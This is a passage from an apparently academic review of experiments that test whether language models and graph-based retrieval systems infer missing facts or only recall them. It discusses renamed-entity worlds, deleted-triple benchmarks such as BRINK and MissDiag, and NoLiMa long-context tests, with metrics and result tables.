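In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of dated facts in the prompt and asked for the next one. One list gave the winners of the Super Bowl, the American football final, for each year from 2000 to 2022, and ended with an incomplete entry for 2023. GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, correctly predicted Kansas City. The smaller GPT-J predicted the previous year's winner, and GPT-3.5 Turbo responded with an apology that it could not predict the future.

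Lee and colleagues then replaced every entity and relation with an arbitrary number. For example, the Super Bowl and the relation "champion" each became 0, and the teams also became numbers, so the prompt was a table of numbers and dates. Across the tests, Hits@1 changed by no more than 0.4%.

In both versions, each possible answer had a short numerical label, and the program read the probability the model assigned to each label as the next word, so the model never had to write a team's name. This removes the problem that may have affected KGT5, because an answer is equally easy to produce whether its name is "Kansas City" or 7.

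Several of the test sets cover years before GPT-NeoX's release in 2022, so its training text could have included reports of the events. It evidently did not need them. But Gastinger and colleagues' baseline forecasts well by repeating past answers, and numbers are just as easy to repeat as names. Lee and colleagues checked whether GPT-NeoX did more than pick the most frequent or most recent answer. On two collections of political events, the right answer came first for these shares of queries:

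| Method | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent past answer | 0.228 | 0.120 |
| Most frequent past answer | 0.243 | 0.141 |
| GPT-NeoX, up to 100 past facts | 0.324 | 0.192 |
| Best method trained on the dataset | 0.332 | 0.223 |

The model therefore found some less obvious pattern in the history, and it performed nearly as well as methods trained on hundreds of thousands of such facts for ICEWS18. This is good evidence that it can use unfamiliar symbols but only weak evidence of inference, since many of the right answers were probably already in the list.

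### Invented worlds

Replacing names with random strings or numbers makes a graph look nothing like the real world. A more elaborate approach is to invent plausible names. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and the city of Toronto becomes Metrovale. The University of Toronto must then become the University of Metrovale, so that its name still shows where it is.

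A program renamed entities in order of dependence, so a city was renamed before its university or hockey team. A language model proposed each new name based on the entity's type and the new names of related entities. Names such as "Torioka" for Tokyo were unacceptable because they still sound Japanese. All dates were shifted by the same number of years, which hides the real dates but keeps parents older than their children.

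Gu and colleagues turned the facts into more than 6,000 linked documents, similar to Wikipedia pages. They had a language model write the documents with invented names, then replaced those with the real names. If the model had written about Austria by name, it might have added something it knew about Vienna. This produced two sets of documents with the same sentences and links, one about the real world and the other about an invented world.

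They then wrote 1,200 questions for each world, with matching pairs. One asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, which takes two steps: Reynolds was born in Vancouver, and George Vancouver gave that city its name. The harder questions take up to four steps. For each pair of tasks, the "knowledge advantage" is

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is performance in the real world and P_S performance in the invented one. For answers to questions, the measure of performance was F1, here computed from the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one and scaled to 100.

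Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2. Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the real questions and close to 0 on the invented ones. This confirms that the models could not infer the answers from the invented names, and real names gave them an advantage of about 20 points.

A single round of document retrieval raised scores in both worlds but widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Alternating between retrieving documents and writing out reasoning steps, a method that builds on chain of thought, reduced the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini compared with answering from memory.

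In the most informative test, the models did not have to search. Each received ten documents, including the two to four it needed. Scores in the invented world then matched or exceeded those in the real one, so these models could combine facts about Caleb Ardent as well as they could combine facts about Geoffrey Hinton when given the right documents. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names sometimes lowered scores because memorised facts interfered with the models' use of the information in the documents.

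With retrieval, most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the search. The retriever, which used GPT-5-mini to index the documents, found fewer of the right ones when the names were invented. Anyone who renames the entities in a RAG system and sees the score drop should check the retriever before attributing the drop to the model that writes the answer.

A second task shows a different use of memory. The models had to follow links from one page to another, for instance from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, in at most 30 steps. When they saw only the links, their success rate was about 30 points higher in the real world for GPT-5-mini and the Kimi models, and about 20 points higher for the others. Access to the full pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini.

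The models' written reasoning helps to explain why. On the way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model's reasoning included the fact that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With links only, GPT-5-mini brought in an entity from outside the material it had been given in 48% of its steps, and Gemini did so in 60%. With the full pages, these figures fell to 35% and 15%. The models were using remembered facts to choose a direction, but they were not recalling the answer, since nobody had published these routes. In the invented world, they had no such facts to use.

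*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new world for each evaluation instead of drawing on an existing graph. Each world has its own documents and questions, so a model cannot have trained on them. The evaluation tests reasoning with harder questions and retrieval with larger collections of documents. The generated datasets were surprisingly difficult for the leading models of early 2025.

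A fully invented world stays free of training-data contamination for longer than a renamed copy of Wikidata, but it has no real counterpart. Gu and colleagues point out that when a model fails in such a world, the reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally uses. Comparing a renamed world with its real counterpart can separate these explanations, because both require the same chain of reasoning.

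### What else new names take away

A name can indicate an entity's type as well as help a model recall memorised facts. A model that rules out "University of Toronto" as a birthplace because it is a university is making a sound inference. If a random string replaces the name, the model has to infer the entity's type from its links, or from its description if that still makes sense. Shuffling names among entities can be worse, because a name may then suggest the wrong type, as when "Harry Potter" belongs to an organisation.

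In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, the scores under shuffled names were correlated with the scores under random strings. This suggests that misleading associations were not the main problem. It does not show whether the loss of type clues was a problem, because neither kind of name preserves them.

Random strings are also harder for models to read and write. KGT5 and GenKGC, which spell out their answers, lost more performance with random strings than SimKGC and kNN-KGE, which choose among candidates. The loss of memorised facts alone would not obviously explain this difference, so some of the drop probably came from difficulty in spelling out the strings.

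A cleaner check is to rename entities that no model could have memorised anything about. In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated random graphs and wrote six kinds of problem about them, such as finding the shortest route between two points. They wrote questions about each graph using four kinds of names: standard labels, random identifiers, meaningful names, and a noisy mixture that requires matching different names for the same thing. They used fixed templates, so the underlying graph stayed the same when the names changed.

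Renaming entities can lower accuracy even when there was nothing to remember, so it does not measure only the loss of remembered facts. Here, open models did substantially worse with random identifiers, while commercial models mostly kept their accuracy but varied unpredictably from one naming scheme to another. Zhou and colleagues also compared random identifiers with text labels in their benchmark for graph-based RAG.

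Invented names of the right type, as in Gu and colleagues' worlds, avoid most of these problems. They are no harder for a model to write than real names, they show each entity's type, and they keep the link between a city and its university. A model can therefore guess where the University of Metrovale is from its name, but this shortcut exists in both worlds, so it should largely cancel out of the difference in scores between them. Lee and colleagues' numerical labels solve only the problem of writing the answer. The numbers hide each entity's type, but the score hardly changed, so this cannot have harmed performance much overall.

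Even with well-chosen names, the knowledge advantage can be larger or smaller than the contribution of memorised answers. A model with no documents may remember that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver, and combine the two facts for the first time when asked. This is extrapolation by the definition used here, but renaming Reynolds prevents it as well as recall, because the model no longer has the premises. The advantage also includes guesses from the sound of a name, such as BERT's guess about Jean Marais. It can be too small if memories interfere with reading and lower the score for real names.

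A score that stays the same under new names is easier to interpret than one that falls. Given the right documents, the models did equally well with Hinton and with Ardent, so there was no drop to explain. However, real names could have helped on some questions and hurt on others, with the two effects cancelling out.

Training can also reduce some of the difficulty with unfamiliar names. Yuan and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to write out the graph described in a question and pass it to a conventional program for calculation. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for recovering the correct links, whatever the names. It then answered an average of 95.8% of the test problems correctly, compared with 89.1% for the same model after ordinary training on worked examples with the same tools. On questions with unfamiliar names and stories, its accuracy dropped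 by 7.8 points, compared with 15.8 points after ordinary training. Because the stories changed along with the names, the improvement cannot be attributed to names alone. Still, the conventional program did the graph calculations in both cases, so much of what the model had to improve was how it read the questions.

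## Experiments that remove the direct statement from the retrieved context

Replacing the names stops a model from using what it remembers about the Bieber family, but a system can still look up the hasBrother triple in the graph. Deletion experiments keep the names and remove (Justin, hasBrother, Jaxon), then test whether a system can still reach Jaxon through the parent and child triples.

The Bieber example comes from the most careful of these tests, Zhou and colleagues' Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge (BRINK). All six graph-based RAG systems they tested became much worse at finding an answer when its triple was removed, although the graph still held enough information to infer it. This is the central evidence that such systems do well when the answer is stated and worse when they must infer it. It is weaker evidence about the language models inside them, because most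 of the failures happened before the model had the relevant facts.

### From a rule to a question

BRINK starts with a program called AMIE3, which searches a graph for rules that its triples tend to follow. One such rule is

hasParent(X, Z) and hasChild(Z, Y) ⇒ hasSibling(X, Y)

where X, Y and Z stand for any entities. The triples before the arrow are the premises and the one after it is the conclusion. AMIE3 begins with a bare conclusion and adds premises one at a time.

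A rule's support is the number of its conclusions that appear in the graph along with their premises. If the premises above hold for 100 pairs of people and the graph lists 45 of those pairs as siblings, the support is 45. The rule's confidence is the share of cases with the premises that also have the conclusion, which here is 45/100, or 0.45. Its head coverage is the share of all sibling triples in the graph that the rule accounts for. If the graph has 300 sibling triples, the head coverage is 45/300, or 0.15.

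AMIE3 also calculates a more lenient confidence, which counts a missing conclusion as a failure only if the graph lists another sibling for the same person. If the graph lists at least one sibling for X in 60 of the 100 cases, the lenient confidence is 45/60, or 0.75. Zhou and colleagues set minimums of 0.3 for ordinary confidence, 0.4 for lenient confidence and 0.1 for head coverage. They limited rules to a length of three for the simplest graph and four for the other two.

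For each rule, the researchers chose up to 30 cases in which the graph contained both the premises and the conclusion. (The limit must have been higher for the largest graph, where 235 rules produced 34,651 questions.) They deleted the conclusion and kept the premises, ensuring that no deletion removed a premise needed elsewhere. GPT-4 then turned each deleted triple into a question about one of its two entities, chosen at random. The answer key included every correct answer from the original graph, since a question may have several; Justin, for example, may have more than one brother. The researchers also removed some of the questions that shared a very common answer.

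| Graph | Triples | Triples deleted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (artificial family trees) | 17,615 | 1,830 | 2,165 |
| FB15k-237 | 204,087 | 5,904 | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 34,651 |

A tenth of the questions are the test set. Unless stated otherwise, random numbers replace entity names (Barack Obama becomes 39, for example), so a system cannot answer from memory.

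### Hard Hits Rate

Many of the questions have several correct answers, and each question was written around one answer whose triple is gone. Zhou and colleagues call this the hard answer. Hits@Any is the share of questions for which a system gives at least one correct answer, and Hits@Hard is the share for which it gives the hard one. The Hard Hits Rate is then

HHR = Hits@Hard ÷ Hits@Any.

Suppose a system attempts 100 questions. With the complete graph, it gives at least one correct answer to 80 questions and the hard answer to 60, so its HHR is 60/80, or 75%. With the incomplete graph, it gives at least one correct answer to 60 and the hard answer to 15, so its HHR is 25%. Hits@Any falls by only 25%, but the number of hard answers found falls by 75%.

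Hits@Any falls less because other correct answers may still be in the graph. One question in the Family set asks for the brother of person 139, who has four brothers. If the graph still lists three of them, a system can look one up without inference, and it may then stop because it has answered the question as worded. A system that misses the hard answer may therefore have searched too little rather than been unable to infer it.

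HHR can also be high for a weak system. A system that answered only 10 of the 100 questions, and gave the hard answer to 8 of them, would have an HHR of 80%, although it found fewer hard answers than the system that found 15. If a question has only one correct answer, every hit counts as a hard hit. HHR should be read together with Hits@Any or replaced by the simpler Hits@Hard.

### How the six systems did

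Three of the systems learned from BRINK's training questions. RoG trains a language model to propose chains of relations, fetches the matching paths and has the model read them. GNN-RAG uses a graph neural network to pick candidate answers, then gives a language model the shortest paths to those candidates. G-Retriever fetches the part of the graph whose text is most similar to the question.

The other three used GPT-3.5 Turbo without further training. In Think-on-Graph (ToG), the model chooses which links to follow through the graph at each step. Plan-on-Graph (PoG) also breaks the question into parts and can correct a wrong choice. StructGPT gives the model a fixed set of operations for fetching facts.

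HHR fell substantially for every system on every graph, including Family, whose relations are very simple. Hits@Any and F1 also fell in most cases. The exception was G-Retriever, which did poorly with either version of the graph. It selects entities by their text, so it often retrieved both the person in the question and the answer whether or not a triple linked them, along with much irrelevant material.

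RoG and GNN-RAG, the two stronger trained systems, lost less than the untrained systems. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) reports F1 scores on Wikidata5m when entities keep their real names. The scores of these two trained systems fell from 0.78 to 0.62 and from 0.79 to 0.68. StructGPT had the best score with the complete graph, 0.81, but dropped to 0.40, and the other two untrained systems fell from 0.71 to 0.34 and from 0.64 to 0.32.

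Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs teaches a system to use indirect paths. This is plausible, but the training and test questions come from a random split of one collection, in which each rule usually produced several questions. Training therefore covered many of the rules used in the test. The trained systems still had to make real inferences by applying those rules to other entities, but this ability may not extend to rules that were absent from training. The systems also ran on different language models, which could account for some of the difference between trained and untrained ones.

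Results by type of rule support this caution. On FB15k-237, Zhou and colleagues found that RoG held up better than PoG on most types of rule. PoG did better on symmetric relations, where if Justin is Jaxon's sibling, then Jaxon is Justin's sibling. A language model can make this inference without further training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RoG did worse here because it had adapted too closely to the patterns in its training questions.

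Zhou and colleagues also varied how entities were labelled. Official Freebase codes, such as /m/02mjmr for Barack Obama, gave nearly the same F1 as random numbers. Ordinary names gave a much higher F1 with both the complete and the incomplete graph, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on memorised facts. Memory probably explains some of the gain, but not all of it, because the renaming experiments found that names also help in other ways. Memory also did not make up for the facts missing from the graph, since StructGPT's F1 on Wikidata5m halved even when it was given every entity's name.

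### Weak rules and leftover statements

A rule can pass the confidence threshold of 0.3 and still be wrong in many cases, even after counting true conclusions that are missing from the graph. The question about person 139 depends on such a rule: if 139 is a child's father and 205 is the child's uncle, then 205 is 139's brother. But a child's uncle may be the mother's brother or an aunt's husband.

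The answer key is still right, because Zhou and colleagues used only cases in which the original graph contained the conclusion. But a careful reader who saw only the premises would have no strong reason to give that answer, so a system that declines to call 205 a brother loses a point for what might be good judgement. Failure on a rule like the one about parents and children is much harder to excuse.

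*GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, contains similar slips. Its introduction infers that Brad Bieber is Justin's uncle because Brad's son Jaxon is Justin's brother, but those premises would normally make Brad Justin's father.

Other questions are easier than they look because their rules need only one premise, which links the same two entities as the deleted triple. These rules are symmetric, reverse a relation, or replace a relation with a broader one. They make up 153 of the 1,066 rules for FB15k-237 and 67 of the 235 for Wikidata5m. The questions involve no bridge entity and resemble the reversed facts that inflated scores on the original FB15k.

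In at least one of the published examples, the answer is still stated outright. The question is "Who is Ian Holm's spouse?" The triple (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm) was deleted, but (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton) remains. The system retrieved it, along with many irrelevant triples about award nominations and types of union, and answered "Marriage". Zhou and colleagues classify this as a failure of reasoning, but the system failed to read an answer that was in its retrieved context. The entity to ask about was chosen at random, so other questions about symmetric relations may have the same flaw.

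An example in the *GR-Agent* paper has a related problem. The question is which country the French department of Calvados is in, and the supposed three-step path goes from Calvados to its capital, Caen, back to Calvados, then to France. Only the last step is needed to answer the question, but one system still answered "Spain".

These flaws push the scores in opposite directions, because weak rules make BRINK too hard as a test of inference while leftover statements make it too easy. The questions also cover only fairly simple logic. Zhou and colleagues note that their rules leave out counting, numerical limits and reasoning about alternatives, so a system that did well on BRINK could still fail at those.

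### Finding the premises and using them

To check that the questions had findable answers, Zhou and colleagues gave two language models the premises and the rule for each question and asked for the conclusion. The models gave the expected answer in these shares of cases:

| Graph | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 88% | 91% |
| FB15k-237 | 86% | 94% |
| Wikidata5m | 84% | 90% |

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the three untrained systems, could usually draw the conclusion when given the necessary rule and facts. This check is lenient because the model does not need to know the rule already or judge whether it is reliable, and there are no irrelevant triples to distract it. The result shows that the models can apply a stated rule to stated facts, but not that they would have come up with the rule themselves.

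Zhou and colleagues then sorted the systems' errors. They counted an error as a retrieval failure if the system had not retrieved any path that supported the right answer, and as a reasoning failure if it had. Retrieval failures outnumbered reasoning failures by about 7 to 3, averaged over graphs and systems. In one retrieval failure, the system had to name the source of a mortgage estimate for New York City. The graph lists the US housing department as the source for Manhattan and records that New York City contains Manhattan. The system retrieved neither fact. It followed links about telephone numbers instead and answered "Pace University".

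Roughly 70% of the errors therefore provide little evidence about whether the model could have combined the facts, because it never received them. Some of these errors are still the language model's own, because it decides which links to follow in ToG and PoG and proposes the chains of relations in RoG. For example, when there is no "brother" entry, working out that the parents' children would give the answer is most of the reasoning. A model that never looks there has failed at that step, although the error counts as a retrieval failure.

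The reasoning failures also vary in kind, as the Ian Holm case shows. BRINK is thus good evidence that whole systems struggle to infer missing facts. This seems to be mainly because they don't search for indirect evidence, and less often because they can't use it.

### Removing evidence near the answer

*MissDiag* compares the effects of deleting different parts of the evidence. Each question comes with a small graph of supporting facts, and the main comparison covers 1,050 questions and 13 systems. Each system answered every question with the full graph and again after each of four kinds of deletion, so differences in score between these conditions cannot be due to different questions.

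Each deletion removed about 30% of the triples and left at least one. Random deletion chose from all the triples. Relation-level deletion removed triples by relation, starting with the most frequent. Deletion near the question's entity removed triples that contained that entity but not the answer. Deletion near the answer removed triples that contained the answer or were one hop away, starting with the closest.

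The systems included older neural networks trained for such questions, methods that put a graph into a prompt, agents such as ToG, and plain language models that read the triples as text. For some of these systems, the table gives the F1 score with the full graph, scaled to 100, and the change in points after three of the deletions.

| System | Full graph | Random | Near the question's entity | Near the answer |
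|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM (trained network) | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | −12.1 |
| ReaRev (trained network) | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −11.9 |
| StructGPT | 52.9 | −9.6 | +0.7 | −13.8 |
| KG-GPT (graph in prompt) | 45.7 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −10.3 |
| ToG | 79.5 | −7.0 | −3.9 | −11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | −6.1 | +0.5 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −17.0 |

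All 13 systems lost the most, between 10.3 and 21.3 points, when the deleted triples were near the answer. For the plain language models, the types of deletion ranked the same by harm when a more tolerant scorer accepted answers with the same meaning. Two of these models were also tested with 10% and 50% of the triples deleted, and deletion near the answer did the most harm at both levels. Deleting triples near the question's entity did little harm, and five systems improved. NSM gained 24.1 points, probably because it had fewer irrelevant links to choose among.

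This clearly shows that the systems depend on facts close to the answer. It does not show that they failed at inference, because *MissDiag* does not guarantee that the answer can still be inferred from the remaining triples. Suppose the graph about Justin has ten triples and three must be deleted. The hasBrother triple and the one linking Jeremy to his child Jaxon both mention Jaxon, so both are among the first candidates for deletion. If both are deleted and no other triple mentions Jaxon, the prompt no longer contains his name, and the systems cannot infer it from the triples that remain.

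The mild effect of deleting triples around the question's entity has a similar explanation. This deletion may remove (Justin, hasParent, Jeremy) and so break the indirect path, but by design it keeps every triple that touches the answer, including the hasBrother triple. A system that can only look things up would hardly be affected. Some of the deleted triples may also have been unnecessary for answering the question.

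Results by graph size fit this account. For the four plain language models, deletion near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points when the supporting graph was small, 13.3 when it was medium-sized and 7.4 when it was large. Larger graphs are more likely to contain another path to the answer, which the models perhaps used. They are also more likely to contain another triple that states the answer, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because the entities kept their names, the models could also have remembered some of the answers. BRINK controls better for restated answers and memory, but it relies on questionable rules.

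### Deleting triples at random

Earlier tests of incomplete graphs had the same gap in their design. Xu and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2024, along with a system called Generate-on-Graph (GoG). They took WebQSP and the more complex CWQ, two collections of questions about Freebase, and identified the triples on the path from each question's entity to its answer. They then deleted 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of these triples at random, together with any other link between the same two entities. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used random deletion on the same two collections and also removed triples along the shortest paths to the answer.

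Nobody checked in these tests whether the answer could still be inferred after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced BRINK, noting that a lower score is not evidence of poor reasoning if the deletion has made the question unanswerable. It is at least as serious a problem that the entities keep their real names, because a language model can then score well by remembering the missing fact instead of inferring it.

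GoG does this deliberately. When its path through the graph breaks off, it asks the language model to supply the missing triple. In the terms used here, that is memorisation standing in for lookup, although the model may sometimes infer the triple from neighbouring facts. El Khatib and Difallah collected results for several systems on this test and added the scores of the same models with no graph at all. These are the percentages of WebQSP questions answered correctly with the complete graph and after the 40% deletion:

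| Language model | No graph | ToG, complete | ToG, 40% deleted | GoG, complete | GoG, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 | – | – |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both systems did worse with a damaged graph than the model did with no graph. The older ToG and GoG figures come from Xu and colleagues' own tests, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about ten points is not small. It seems that a model following a graph may give up or follow a wrong path on questions it could have answered from memory. GPT-5.5 did about as well with a damaged graph as it did alone, so a score of 78.6 after deletion need not involve any inference from the graph.

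With GPT-4, GoG lost only 4.1 points on WebQSP, which suggests that a model with more knowledge is better at supplying the missing facts. But on CWQ, GoG lost more with GPT-4 (14.8 points) than with GPT-3.5 Turbo (11.4 points).

Because the deleted triples are known, researchers can compare them with the triples a system adds. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) found that only 3% to 14% of the triples GoG added matched a deleted one. It also found that between 95% and 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any added triple that lacked support in a text. The systems must therefore have reached most of their correct answers without unsupported triples, for example through a surviving path or the model's memory of the answer.

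BRINK replaces names with numbers so that models cannot answer from memory, and Zhou and colleagues adapted GoG to run on it. In the table, Hits@Hard is the product of the other two measures.

| Graph | Hits@Any | Hits@Hard | HHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Family, incomplete | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FB15k-237, complete | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

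On Family, GoG found the hard answer less than a third as often as before, but its Hits@Any barely changed, so that figure alone would overstate how well it coped with missing facts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GoG, whose design assumes readable names and familiar types of entity, and its low scores with the complete graphs reflect this. Still, the fall within each graph is large, and GoG evidently had few other ways to find an answer when it could not use memorised facts. It was not robust in *MissDiag* either, where the names were real but the model was the small Qwen2.5-7B. Deletion near the answer lowered its score by 19.8 points, compared with 11.4 for ToG and 11.6 for PoG on the same model.

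### Systems that recover part of the loss

If most errors come from not finding the premises, a better search should help. Zhou and colleagues built GR-Agent for this purpose, and it needs no training. It starts from the entity in the question and lists the chains of relations that lead outward, such as hasParent followed by hasSon. It then fills in the chains with actual entities, in this case Justin, Jeremy and Jaxon, and selects the chains relevant to the question. If there is not enough evidence, it searches one hop further.

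On Family and FB15k-237, GR-Agent had the highest HHR of the untrained systems after deletion. On FB15k-237, it also beat RoG and GNN-RAG on the overall balance of Hits@Any and F1. Its HHR was 63.6% for symmetric rules, compared with 50.0% for PoG, and 43.5% for rules that replace a relation with a broader one. RoG still did better on longer chains.

All the untrained systems in this comparison used GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger language model does not explain the difference, but the prompts might. GR-Agent's prompt states that graphs are always incomplete and includes instructions to combine facts and consider reversed relations, while the other systems kept their original prompts. Running PoG with the same instructions would test this explanation. If PoG improved a lot, the earlier results partly measured whether a system was set up to handle gaps in the graph.

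El Khatib and Difallah's system, XoG, leaves much of the inference to a conventional link-prediction program. XoG breaks a question into parts and lists the relations that entities of a given type usually have, so a person with no recorded spouse may still get "spouse" as a candidate relation. ComplEx, the embedding model that did well on the leaky FB15k, then proposes likely entities, and the language model chooses among them. El Khatib and Difallah trained ComplEx on the graph after the deletions, so the missing triples were not in its training data.

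With GPT-3.5 Turbo, XoG fell from 83.7% to 77.6% on WebQSP after the 40% deletion, a loss of 6.1 points, compared with 13.5 for ToG and 12.1 for GoG. XoG still outscored ToG on WebQSP after the same deletion with newer models, scoring 83.8% with GPT-5.5 and 85.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, while ToG scored 78.6% with either. On CWQ with Claude Opus 4.8, XoG and ToG were almost level, at 68.8% and 68.2%. On BRINK's version of Wikidata5m, with real names, XoG's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52. This loss of 0.19 was less than half of StructGPT's, but the two stronger trained systems lost even less.

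El Khatib and Difallah argue that XoG's gains do not come mainly from memorised facts, because the language models did clearly worse without a graph. But GPT-3.5 Turbo alone scored 76.0% on WebQSP, only 1.6 points below XoG with 40% of the crucial triples missing, and above the 72.3% that XoG scored with 80% missing.

Switching off parts of the system gave better evidence. Without link prediction, XoG's score after the 40% deletion dropped from 77.6% to 62.0%, slightly below ToG's. The embedding model therefore accounted for most of what XoG recovered. But link prediction also added 7.5 points when the graph was complete, perhaps because it helped to choose among several recorded candidates, so it did more than infer missing facts.

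Kang and colleagues took a more cautious approach with TGComplete, which adds a missing triple only if it finds a supporting text. Its additions matched a deleted triple 15% to 21% of the time, compared with 3% to 14% for GoG, with no detectable loss in answer accuracy. However, 24% to 50% of the triples it rejected were correct. Kang and colleagues found no supporting passage for 76% to 96% of the correct triples they examined, because few texts mention both entities together. Requiring written support therefore excludes much of what a system would need to infer.

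XoG's remaining errors again come mostly from the search. In a separate test, El Khatib and Difallah varied how often the right entity was among the 100 candidates offered to the language model. The model's accuracy closely tracked that frequency, so it could generally identify the right entity when it was among the candidates.

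## Experiments that remove shared words between question and evidence

The systems that Zhou and colleagues tested failed mostly because they never found the premises they needed. Systems that search by matching words would be expected to fail this way, since indirect evidence often shares few words with the question. Other researchers have tested language models for the same weakness by leaving the evidence in the text and writing questions that share almost no words with it.

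### NoLiMa

The usual test of language models on long inputs hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text, the haystack. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used needles that began "The secret passphrase is" and ended with five random characters, then asked "What is the secret passphrase?" A model can find such a needle by matching the word "passphrase", which is rare in novels.

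Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed the shared words in NoLiMa, a benchmark they introduced in 2025. It hides a sentence, the needle, in text from books, the haystack. Each needle names a character and gives one fact about that character, such as "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The easier, one-hop question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question asks which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish of salt cod, so the model also has to know that Brandade contains fish. The full set has 58 combinations of needle and question, and *HeadMem* (2026) placed the needle for each at five depths, from one tenth to nine tenths of the way through the haystack.

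The needle is indirect evidence, because no sentence in the text states what Stuart can't eat. The model has to use memorised knowledge of what vegans eat, but it cannot have memorised the answer, since the researchers added the fact about Stuart to the text. A correct answer is therefore extrapolation, unless the model picked the right character by chance.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 12 models that supposedly handle at least 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, and its score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

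Small models still perform very poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares it with QA-1, which consists of ordinary questions about a set of documents and isn't designed to avoid shared words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each length in tokens.

| Model | Test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
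| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

The gap between the two tests overstates the effect of shared words, because NoLiMa also requires background knowledge. The effect of length is more informative. When the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11% of its QA-1 score and 53% of its NoLiMa score. The inference about vegans is the same at every length, so the steeper fall on NoLiMa suggests that the model had trouble finding the needle.

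### Scores of newer models

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran a version of NoLiMa with haystacks of up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. They placed four needles at four depths, which gives 16 cases for each length and type of question. These are the numbers of correct answers when the models gave only an answer:

| Model | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 10,000 | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
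|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 14 | 13 | – |

Removing shared words or lengthening the text hardly reduced GPT-5's performance. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the strongest current models probably do at least as well. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 still have the weakness. Sonnet 4.5 could not take in a million characters, and at 700,000 it answered 8 of 16 two-hop questions correctly.

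There are only sixteen cases, and all of them involve veganism or lactose intolerance. A difference of two or three correct answers means little, and Gemini 3 Flash's apparent improvement on longer texts is probably noise.

Length alone doesn't explain Sonnet's result. Banerjee and colleagues also built haystacks from unrelated one-sentence facts and asked questions that combined two inserted facts, for example about a company and its product. Sonnet answered at least 93% of these questions correctly at lengths up to 700,000 characters. They attribute the high scores to the other sentences being worded so differently that the two facts were easy to pick out.

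Chain of thought helps most with two-hop questions. When the models had to cite the lines they relied on, adding a short written explanation raised two-hop accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points and one-hop accuracy by 2.2. All the models tested improved on two-hop questions. Writing "Brandade contains fish" likely helps because it turns the two-hop question into a one-hop question and gives the model a better word to search with.

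### Failing to find the passage and failing to infer

If a model fails to identify who should avoid Brandade, it may have missed the sentence about Stuart, or it may have found the sentence but failed to connect it to the question. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures, but varying the context length and the question separately can.

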